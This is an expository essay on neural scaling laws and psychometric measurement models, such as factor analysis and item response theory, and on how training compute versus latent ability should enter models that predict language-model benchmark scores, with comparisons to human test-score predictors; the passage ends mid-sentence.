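# Neural scaling laws and how they should enter models of language-model benchmark performance

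## What scaling laws and measurement models are

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known ones give a large language model's error at predicting text as a function of the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the amount of computation used in training. The error falls smoothly as these grow, over many orders of magnitude, and developers use the formulas to decide how large a model to build and how long to train it.

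Users mostly care whether a model can do things like solve mathematics problems or write working code. These abilities are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores tend to rise with scale, but a score on one set of questions is an imperfect sign of the underlying ability. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human tests, and they handle it with measurement models, which explain observed scores by abilities that can't be observed directly, plus error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how researchers applied scaling laws and measurement models to language models separately. Social scientists used their models of human cognition and left out scale, while computer scientists adapted scaling laws and left out measurement error.

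### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training changes little by little to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Three quantities describe the scale of training: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run.

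Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. The estimate leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another across a passage. These are a small share of the total unless the passage is very long compared with the width of the network.

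Cross-entropy loss measures the prediction error. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 for p = 1, 0.69 for p = 1/2 and 4.6 for p = 1/100. The model's loss is the average over many tokens of held-out text, which the developers kept out of training. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven, for the right token. A program that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of 10.8.

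### The power law and its floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data was plentiful, so that only size held the model back, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

This is a power law. Multiplying N by a constant factor always multiplies the loss by a constant factor, here 0.95 for every doubling, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Loss also followed a power law in dataset size, with an exponent of 0.095, and in optimally allocated compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

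Taken literally, the formula lets the loss fall to zero as N grows. That cannot happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. From more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, they fitted

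L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which uses the true distribution of the text. It should equal the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A/N^α is the loss added by limiting the network to N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the further loss added by training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

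The team's own model, Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. N^0.34 is about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives a size term of 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data term 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. Doubling the parameters to 140 billion reduces the size term to 0.066 and the loss to 1.919. Doubling the tokens to 2.8 trillion instead reduces the data term to 0.134 and the loss to 1.908. Either change doubles the compute, but by these coefficients the extra data lowers the loss by 0.029 and the extra parameters by only 0.018. These reductions are more substantial relative to the original model's distance from the floor, which is only 0.247. With the original amount of data, adding parameters could never bring the loss below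 1.853, because the data term would remain.

The floor also explains why the exponents in the two papers look so different. The 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues describes the whole loss, while the 0.34 of Hoffmann and colleagues describes only the part above E. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the irreducible part can make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value. For the same reason, drawing a straight line through raw losses on logarithmic axes is generally the wrong way to fit a power law, because the losses follow a straight line only after the floor is subtracted.

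### Two corrections to the record

The published coefficients turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures, and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Rounding caused part of the error in the original coefficients. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the error came from a fitting program that stopped before it had found the best values, as members of the original team confirmed. With the new coefficients, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, and doubling the parameters or doubling the tokens now lowers it by almost the same amount, 0.0175 and 0.0168 respectively, as expected for a model whose makers had divided their compute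 well. The new coefficients imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original coefficients implied about 70.

The standard error on the new B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate, but the practical conclusions are more robust than the individual numbers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula under three interpretations of those counts and found no meaningful change in the coefficients or in the 20-to-1 ratio.

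The other correction concerns how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as C^0.5, or about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and did better on a large range of benchmarks. They attributed the earlier result to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time, because Kaplan and colleagues had not adapted it to the length of each run.

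That explanation accounts for little of the difference. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time. On one dataset of web text, the exponent started at 0.835. Counting the computation in the network's last layer, which the older paper had ignored, lowered it to 0.706. Shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training, which was far too long for small models, lowered it to 0.602. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which was supposed to explain the difference, lowered it only to 0.571. Choosing batch size and other optimiser settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.497, and this last setup used no decay.

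Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also concluded that the Hoffmann result was right, but used a different method. The older study had left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. These are a negligible part of a large network but a big part of a small one, and the older study used mostly small networks. When Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from the Hoffmann formula and analysed them with the older counting rule and size range, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the older study's 0.73. They therefore attribute most of the gap to counting, whereas in the experiments of Porian and colleagues the last layer accounts for a little over a third of it. How much each cause contributes is still disputed, but no one in the dispute defends the older exponent.

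Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the additive formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for N and D. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that, on one large collection of training runs, roughly halves the error for runs inside the fitted range and cuts the error for larger models by about two thirds. But the additive formula already accounts for 99.5% of the variance in those runs, so the improvement matters more for planning training runs than for modeling benchmark scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating scaling laws as local empirical models because their slopes can differ between regimes, and that seems the right approach here.

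### Why power laws at all

Researchers still disagree about where the power laws come from. Most explanations trace them to power laws in the data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and that networks learn the most common skills first. After a network has learned n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is the sum of the frequencies of the unlearned skills, which shrinks as n^−α. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, then this loss follows a power law in N. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from text alone, without any adjustable constant. More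 data lets a model detect fainter correlations between distant tokens, and so use more context. They calculated the exponent from how fast correlations fade with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context. It agreed well with the loss curves of small Transformers on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

Barkeshli and colleagues, however, trained small Transformers on random walks through a random graph, data that contains no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of the networks fix the exponents and that the data affects only coefficients such as A and B. They predict that the loss above the floor falls as N^−1/3 and D^−1/3, and as C^−1/6 when developers divide compute well between model size and data. The data exponents in the two Hoffmann fits,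 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third, which is encouraging but not decisive. Part of the theory concerns how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the supporting measurements in real language models come from the output layer and do not identify the mechanism for the whole network. Liu and Gore allow that both explanations may be right, with the data setting the exponent early in training and the general mechanisms taking over later. Both explanations concern loss averaged over all kinds of text and leave open how the score on any particular benchmark will change with scale.

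### The factor model

Measurement models start from the scores. Suppose that many language models have taken the same several benchmarks. The linear factor model describes the results of each one as

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of the model's benchmark scores, f is a list of its latent abilities, also called factors, and e is a list of errors. By convention, L in this equation is the table of loadings, the weights with which each ability affects each benchmark, rather than the loss. With a single factor, each score is a loading times the ability, plus an error. Suppose scores are standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8. A model whose ability is one standard deviation above the average should score 0.8 on that benchmark. If it scores 1.1, the error is 0.3.

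The error term covers everything that affects one benchmark and not the others. Some of it is real but narrow skill. Kearns also lists unwanted sources: test questions that leaked into the training data, mistakes in the answer key, and results that change when somebody rephrases a question or changes a name in it. Principal component analysis, a related method, has no separate term for this error.

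The analyst cannot observe f or L and has to infer both from the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on one factor, with unrelated errors. The correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72 for the first and second, 0.54 for the first and third, and 0.48 for the second and third. From these correlations alone, the analyst can recover the first loading. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the first benchmark and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, the square of 0.9. The other loadings follow in the same way. Each squared loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, in this case 81%, 64% and 36%.

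A single factor can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations among three benchmarks. With four or more, there are more correlations than loadings, so a one-factor model may not fit. If one factor is not enough, the analyst adds others, perhaps one for reasoning and one for factual knowledge. A factor that loads on every benchmark is called a general factor. It could be an intellectual ability or simply the number of parameters, because any quantity that raises all scores together produces the same pattern of correlations.

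### Item response curves

Item response theory (IRT) goes down to the individual question. The outcome there is right or wrong, so the theory has to supply a probability, and a linear formula will not do, because its values can fall below 0 or rise above 1. IRT passes the linear formula through the logistic function,

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t),

an S-shaped curve that turns any number t into a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The logits of 10% and 1% are −2.2 and −4.6.

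IRT comes in three common versions, which differ in how many numbers describe a question. The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − z).

When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. In this version all questions have curves of the same steepness, although in practice some separate strong test-takers from weak ones much better than others do. The two-parameter version therefore adds a discrimination d for each question:

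p = σ(d(θ − z)).

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, fit both of these to language models. Neither has room for luck. On a multiple-choice question a test-taker who knows nothing will still be right some of the time, and the three-parameter version adds a guessing level g to allow for that:

p = g + (1 − g) σ(d(θ − z)).

Consider a question with four options, so that g = 0.25, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. (The one-parameter column has a discrimination of 1 and no guessing.)

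| Ability θ | One-parameter | Two-parameter | Three-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 91% |

The two-parameter curve predicts that the weakest test-taker will almost certainly fail, which is unrealistic when a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The three-parameter curve levels off at 25% instead, and at θ = 1, where ability equals difficulty, it is halfway between chance and certainty. Guessing also makes correct answers from weak test-takers less informative. At θ = 0 the chance of a correct answer is 34%, but on the usual reading of the formula the test-taker knows the answer only 12% of the time, so about two in three correct answers are lucky guesses.

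To fit such a model, the analyst collects a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, and searches for the abilities and question parameters that make the table most probable. The curves depend only on the difference between θ and z, so the zero point of the ability scale is arbitrary. Analysts usually set it to the average ability of the test-takers.

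A two-parameter IRT model is in effect a one-factor model on the logit scale. The logit of its curve is dθ − dz, a loading times an ability plus a constant, where the discrimination d is the loading.

### Why loss and scores need different curves

Loss has one boundary that matters, the floor E. A program that gives every token equal probability has a loss of 10.8, which is a natural starting point, but trained models lie so far below it that it doesn't affect the shape of the curve. A power law suits this situation because each doubling then removes a fixed fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so loss approaches the floor without reaching it.

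A benchmark score has a lower and an upper bound. On four-option questions, a model that has learned nothing useful scores about 25%, and no model can exceed 100%. Small models often score near the lower bound and strong ones near the upper, with a steep climb in between. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of compute soon exceeds the upper bound. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 40% to 60%, the line predicts 100% after two more such increases and 120% after a third. A power law for the error rate keeps predicted scores below 100%, but for small enough models it predicts more than 75% wrong answers, which is worse than guessing.

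A logistic curve can keep predicted scores between the guessing rate, g, and 100%. For a multiple-choice test, the formula (score − g)/(1 − g) first removes the effect of guessing. With g = 0.25, it turns 40% into 0.20 and 60% into 0.47, which are 1.25 apart on the logit scale. Three more steps of 1.25, converted back to scores, give 82%, 94% and 98%.

Near the ceiling, a logistic curve in log compute approaches a power law. When t is large, 1 − σ(t) is very nearly e^−t, so if t rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the error rate is then proportional to compute raised to a negative power. The logistic curve differs from the power law mainly in its bend at the bottom.

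Log scale is the natural variable in both scaling laws and IRT models. The log of the size term in the loss formula is ln A − α ln N, which is linear in ln N, and the logit of an IRT curve is linear in θ. Truong and colleagues report that, for the models they studied, θ rises roughly linearly with log compute. This raises the question of whether log compute belongs in these equations and, if so, where. One could replace θ with log compute and drop latent abilities, or keep θ and let it depend on log compute. One could also leave log compute out and estimate ability from scores alone, as psychologists do with people, or use scores as a substitute for log compute.

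## Why scale predicts language models' scores when nothing comparable predicts people's

Psychologists usually estimate a person's ability from test answers alone, because they have no measure of a person comparable to a language model's training compute. Kearns treats this as the main difference between the two cases, arguing that scale dominates language models' scores whereas human populations have no scaling laws. The claim is mostly right about language models, though a lot depends on which models one compares. It is too strong about people, because several measured inputs correlate with human test scores, and some of the largest testing programmes include them in their measurement models. However, these inputs predict individuals' scores only weakly.

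Suppose that a test-taker's score, on the logit scale or another unbounded one, is a + βx + e, where x is an input such as log compute and e is everything else. The share of the variance in scores that x explains is

R² = β²Var(x) / (β²Var(x) + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of e. This share is also the square of the correlation between x and the score. It is high when the slope β is steep, when the test-takers differ greatly in x, or when they differ little in other respects.

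### What sets language models apart

The developer of a language model chooses the number of parameters and training tokens, which together determine the training compute, so nobody has to infer compute from how the model behaves. The record has gaps, though. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, assembled scores and compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and had to collect token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers. For 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, they relied on outside estimates that they regard as very uncertain. Errors in the compute figures flatten the fitted slope, but compute varies so widely across models that even if the figures were typically wrong by a factor of two, the slope would be only about 9% too low.

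Compute varies far more among models than any input to learning varies among people. In the same data, the model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as the model at the 5th. Kearns shows a trend, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, of training compute growing tenfold every 1.2 years since the Transformer appeared in 2017, compared with about every five years before that. By contrast, a well-educated adult may have had twice as many years of schooling as a poorly educated one, and healthy adult brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two.

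Language models are also alike in many ways other than size, which keeps σ² down. Nearly all of them are Transformers first trained to predict the next token, mostly on text from the Internet. People differ in their genes, their upbringing, what they happened to study and how hard they tried on the day of the test.

More compute also improves performance on many tasks at once. Internet text contains political arguments, worked mathematics and historical facts, so a model that predicts it better has to get better at all of these. Kearns traces the idea to McCann and colleagues, who in 2018 recast summarisation, sentiment analysis and other tasks as questions and answers in plain text, so that a model could do them all by predicting the next token. A year later, Radford and colleagues found that larger models trained on Internet text seemed to improve on all such tasks. This feature distinguishes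 models from people less than the others do, because schooling also raises people's scores on many kinds of test.

### The nearest human counterparts

Brain volume is the closest thing a person has to a parameter count. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ. If somebody's brain is one standard deviation larger than average, the best guess of their IQ rises by 3.6 points, but the typical error of that guess is 14.6 points, compared with 15 when brain volume is unknown.

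Researchers dispute the exact correlation between brain volume and intelligence. The first study to use MRI scans of healthy men reported 0.51 from only 20 men, and a 2005 meta-analysis found 0.33. Gignac and Bates later selected a subset of studies and argued that the true value for the best intelligence tests is about 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable combinations of which studies to include and how to pool them. Their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were 0.26 or lower. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 from a single sample of 18,426 British adults, which avoids the problem of pooling. Even a correlation of 0.40 would account for only 16% of the variance. The review also notes that men and women differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average intelligence, so volume cannot be all that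 matters.

Schooling resembles training data or training time. People who score well tend to stay in education longer, so a simple correlation can't show how much schooling raises scores. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore included only studies that tried to isolate the effect of schooling. Some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. Others used reforms such as Norway's in the 1960s, which added two years of compulsory schooling in different municipalities at different times. A third group followed people over many years and adjusted for an earlier intelligence test. Across 42 datasets with 615,812 people, an extra year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points, and the benefit appeared in every broad category of cognitive ability.

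The estimates were 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an additional year of basic education and 1.20 for a year of higher education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* casts doubt on the last estimate. The earlier test measures ability with error, so adjusting for it doesn't remove all of the original difference between people, and the remainder can look like an effect of higher education.

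These are effects per year, so converting them to a share of variance requires assuming how much schooling varies. If its standard deviation were 2.5 years and each year added 2 IQ points, schooling would account for (2 × 2.5)²/15², or 11%, of the variance in IQ. That is more than brain volume explains, but it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

The third candidate is family background. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, measures it with an index of socio-economic status that combines parents' occupations, parents' education and possessions in the home. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that the index accounts for 12% of the variation within a country in science and mathematics scores and 9% in reading, on average across the OECD's members, which are mostly rich countries. A one-unit increase in the index is associated with 36 more points in science,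 where the middle 80% of students span 258 points. The share of variation the index accounts for is at least 20% in five countries, including Luxembourg and Romania, and below 7% in 23 others.

These shares are for 2025 and are hard to compare with those from earlier rounds. Pedro (2026), in *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong!*, reports an analysis by Marc Colomer and colleagues, who noticed that PISA measured home possessions quite differently in 2022. The shares for reading and mathematics have fallen by about 4 percentage points, and some of that drop may come from the new questions.

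None of the three is close to being a scaling law. The best predictor of a person's test score is usually their score on another test, but that score results from the same abilities and explains little about what produced them.

### Background variables in human measurement models

It would still be wrong to say that human testing ignores such variables. PISA and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which surveys pupils in the United States, give each student only part of the full set of questions. The answers therefore leave a student's ability rather uncertain. To make up for this, both programmes add a regression on background information to the IRT model:

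θ = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + u.

Here θ is the student's ability, the x's are facts from questionnaires (such as parents' education), the γ's are their weights, and u is the part of ability that background does not predict. This is called a latent regression because its outcome, ability, is not directly observed. Statisticians combine the regression with the student's answers to draw several plausible values of θ for each student. They use these values to estimate group averages and spreads, not to grade individuals. Explanatory IRT is a wider family of such models, in which observed facts, such as the number of steps in an arithmetic problem, can also predict a question's difficulty.

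A simplified calculation with the PISA figures suggests how little background adds for one student. Take a student one unit above average on the socio-economic index. One unit is worth about 0.36 standard deviations of science ability, and since the index explains 12% of the variance, the prediction has an error variance of 0.88. Suppose that the test answers by themselves point to an ability of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5 and so an error variance of 0.25. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives

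(0.36/0.88 + 1.0/0.25) / (1/0.88 + 1/0.25) = 0.86.

Without the background information, the estimate would start from the general average of 0, with a variance of 1, and come out at 0.80. So family background moves the estimate by 0.06 standard deviations, or about 6 PISA points. The real regressions use many more variables, which together predict better than one index. But they are meant to get the differences between groups right, and if the test is reasonably informative, any one student's estimate still depends mostly on the student's answers.

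### How much of the variation compute explains

For language models, Mertens and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the role of compute. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and corrected them for guessing. They then fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + (period effect) + (developer effect) + ε,

where y is the corrected score and C is training compute. The period effect captures techniques that spread through the whole field, with releases divided into three periods of nine months to a year each. (Such progress can also be expressed as a multiple of compute.) The developer effect captures what a company does better or worse than others with the same resources. There are separate effects for ten major developers and for three groups of smaller ones. Whatever is peculiar to a single model goes into ε.

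The slope β is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. Ten times the compute therefore raises the log-odds by 0.79, which takes a corrected score from 50% to 69%.

The whole equation explains 53% of the variance in log-odds. Its parts overlap, because later models and those of rich companies also tend to have more compute, and a regression credits the overlap to whichever variable enters first. Mertens and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages the gain in R² from each part over every possible order of entry. Compute accounts for 32% of the variance, developers for 14% and release period for about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models and may reflect fine-tuning, specialisation or luck. Among the 122 models from the major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the unexplained part falls to 36%, presumably because small developers do more unusual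 things.

They also conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. To calculate this, they took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, added up the regression terms for each, and divided the compute term by the total. The result was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The 32%, by contrast, is the share of variance that compute explains across 809 models, most of them far from the top. Compute can therefore be the main reason why a model with an exceptional amount of it performs so well, and still explain only a third of the differences among models in general.

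The frontier percentages also depend on the choice of baselines. Developer effects are measured relative to small developers and period effects relative to the first period, so other baselines would give different percentages. Comparing Llama 2 70B directly with GPT-4.5 avoids this problem. Compute rose from about 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or 3.7 tenfold increases, which add 2.9 to the log-odds at 0.79 each. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the move from Meta to OpenAI adds 0.3. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of only 2.5 in log-odds, because GPT-4.5 did less well relative to OpenAI's usual performance for a given amount of compute than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. By this accounting, the contribution from compute alone is larger than the whole improvement.

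That conclusion assumes the same slope for models of all sizes. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. If the slope were 0.47 over the whole range between the two frontier models, compute would contribute 1.7, or about two thirds of the gain instead of all of it. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate. Without the 16 models that depend on such estimates, the best model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute still contributes more than anything else.

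The results may not apply to today's leading models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which use additional compute to work through a problem before answering, because they had no record of that compute. When they added the ten such models they had found, the variance shares did not change, but progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute. The results also vary by benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute was again the main factor at the frontier, but individual models deviated much more from the trend. A model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 186 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro.

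### What happens when models have similar compute

The 32% also depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. If compute is roughly normally distributed on a log scale, the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 3.29 standard deviations apart. A ratio of 1,321 is 3.12 tenfold steps, so the standard deviation of log₁₀C is 3.12/3.29 = 0.95. With β = 0.79, β²Var(x) is then 0.56. For this to be 32% of the total, σ² must be 1.19. (This ignores the overlap between compute and the other variables, so it is only an approximation of the regression.)

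Now keep the slope and σ² as they are and change only the spread of compute:

| Compute at the 95th percentile relative to the 5th | Standard deviation of log₁₀C | Variance explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times | 1.82 | 63% |
| 1,321 times | 0.95 | 32% |
| 100 times | 0.61 | 16% |
| 10 times | 0.30 | 4.6% |
| 2 times | 0.09 | 0.4% |

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds in every row. Statisticians call the decline in the last column range restriction. Someone who compared only models with similar budgets would find almost no correlation between compute and scores, and might conclude that compute doesn't matter.

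The formula's other term, σ², can change the result just as much. Among the major developers, once developer and release period are accounted for, the 41-fold gap in efficiency corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.50 in log-odds, so σ² is about 0.25. Compute would then explain about 70% of the remaining variance over the full range of compute and 19% over a tenfold range. Within a model family, where one developer uses one recipe at several sizes, σ² should be even smaller.

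Range restriction also seems to largely explain why brain volume predicts people's scores poorly. Adults' brains are similar in size, with a standard deviation in volume of roughly a tenth of the average, or 0.04 on a log₁₀ scale. If language models differed as little in compute, then by the formula above, compute would explain about 0.1% of the variance in their scores, far less than the 6% that brain volume explains in people. Brain volume is therefore the better predictor relative to its range, though the correlation is not necessarily causal and can't safely be extrapolated to brains ten times the normal size.

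Age is an even better example, because testers restrict its range on purpose. PISA tests only 15-year-olds, and IQ tests compare children with others of the same age. The OECD estimates that students around that age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. If PISA tested equal numbers of children at every age over a ten-year span, and they gained 20 points each year, the variance due to age would be 20² × 10²/12, or about 3,300. The variance among students of one age is about 10,200, so age would explain a quarter of the total, twice as much as socio-economic status does. The true figure would probably be higher, since younger children learn faster. Age is therefore something like a scale variable for people, but the design of the tests removes it before anyone calculates correlations.

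### Why models are not a random sample

PISA's samples represent a population that researchers can define and count. The OECD reports that the test does not cover about 12% of 15-year-olds in its member countries. There is no such population of language models. Most of the data in this field comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face that accepted models from anyone until March 2025.

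Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 of its entries and warned against treating them as independent. Many are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained a little further for a particular purpose. Others are merges, which combine the parameters of several models, or quantizations, which store the parameters with less precision to save memory. These entries derive from a small number of base models, so counting them separately makes statistical estimates look more precise than they are and gives too much weight to the most popular families. The identity of a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

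The data of Mertens and colleagues has the same problem, because 770 of its leaderboard models derive from only 211 base models. The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of models per base and ρ is the correlation between the scores of models with the same base. Here m is 3.65. If ρ were 0.8, the 770 models would provide about as much information as 247 independent ones, and less if most of them derived from a few bases. Mertens and colleagues partly account for this by clustering their standard errors by developer, which is one reason the standard error on the slope is as large as 0.19 despite the 809 models.

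Shared bases also affect the variance shares. Fine-tuning uses relatively few tokens, so a fine-tuned model has almost the same training compute as its base, and Mertens and colleagues used the base's token count when the model's own was unknown. Compute therefore cannot explain why two fine-tunes of the same base score differently, and that difference is counted in the unexplained 47%. A leaderboard with more fine-tunes would tend to show a smaller share for compute, even if the advantage of larger base models stayed the same.

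Developers also choose which models to release. A small model that scores badly for its size has little use and may never be released, while a company that has spent heavily on a large model has good reason to release it even if it is slightly disappointing. If this happens, the published small models are better than small models in general, and the fitted slope is too shallow. Developers can also report scores selectively. Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that commercial developers' selective reporting distorted the comparison of models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Nobody knows how many models and results are unpublished, so both kinds of selection are hard to correct for.

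## The view that scores should be predicted directly from scale

Developers want to know how well a language model will do on benchmarks before they train it. Latent abilities are not much help, because analysts estimate them from the model's answers, which don't exist yet. But developers already know how much training compute they plan to use. On one view, analysts should therefore predict benchmark scores the way scaling laws predict loss, directly from compute (or parameters and tokens), without estimating abilities.

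People can hold this view and still accept that abilities exist. They argue that forecasting a future model's score through its ability requires forecasting the ability first, most obviously from compute, so the ability seems like an unnecessary step. It also adds many constants. With 100 models and 12 benchmarks, a curve with two coefficients per benchmark takes 24 numbers. A one-factor model takes 124, because it needs a loading and an average for each benchmark and an ability for each model, and every new model adds one more.

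A direct law also makes testable predictions. A developer can fit it to small models and use it to predict a large model's score before training starts, and anyone who knows the compute can later compare the prediction with the actual score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), having such predictions early can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

The case for predicting scores directly from scale is strongest when one developer trains a series of models with one recipe. Compute explains only about a third of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores across public models, but little besides compute varies within such a series.

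### From GPT-3's scores to a logistic law

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, made an early attempt to predict scores from scale, using the eight Transformers of different sizes in the GPT-3 paper. Finnveden first corrected the scores for guessing and, where a human score was available, assumed a maximum about 5% above it instead of 100%. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and weighted each category equally in the average, so that arithmetic, with ten benchmarks, would not have too much influence.

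Model size was a poor variable to plot the scores against, because all eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far more than optimal for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size and a trend against size would have been too flat. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss, fitted straight lines and S-curves, and converted loss to compute with the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues. This method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

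Most categories improved at similar rates, but arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat at first and then rose abruptly. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, too pessimistic. Finnveden tentatively concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three more tenfold increases in compute, costing around $1 billion, and would more likely than not arrive after five or six. Those compute estimates were probably too high, because Finnveden made them before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected how compute should be divided between model size and data.

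The S-curve can also take compute itself as its input. Owen used this form in 2024, and with the correction for guessing it is

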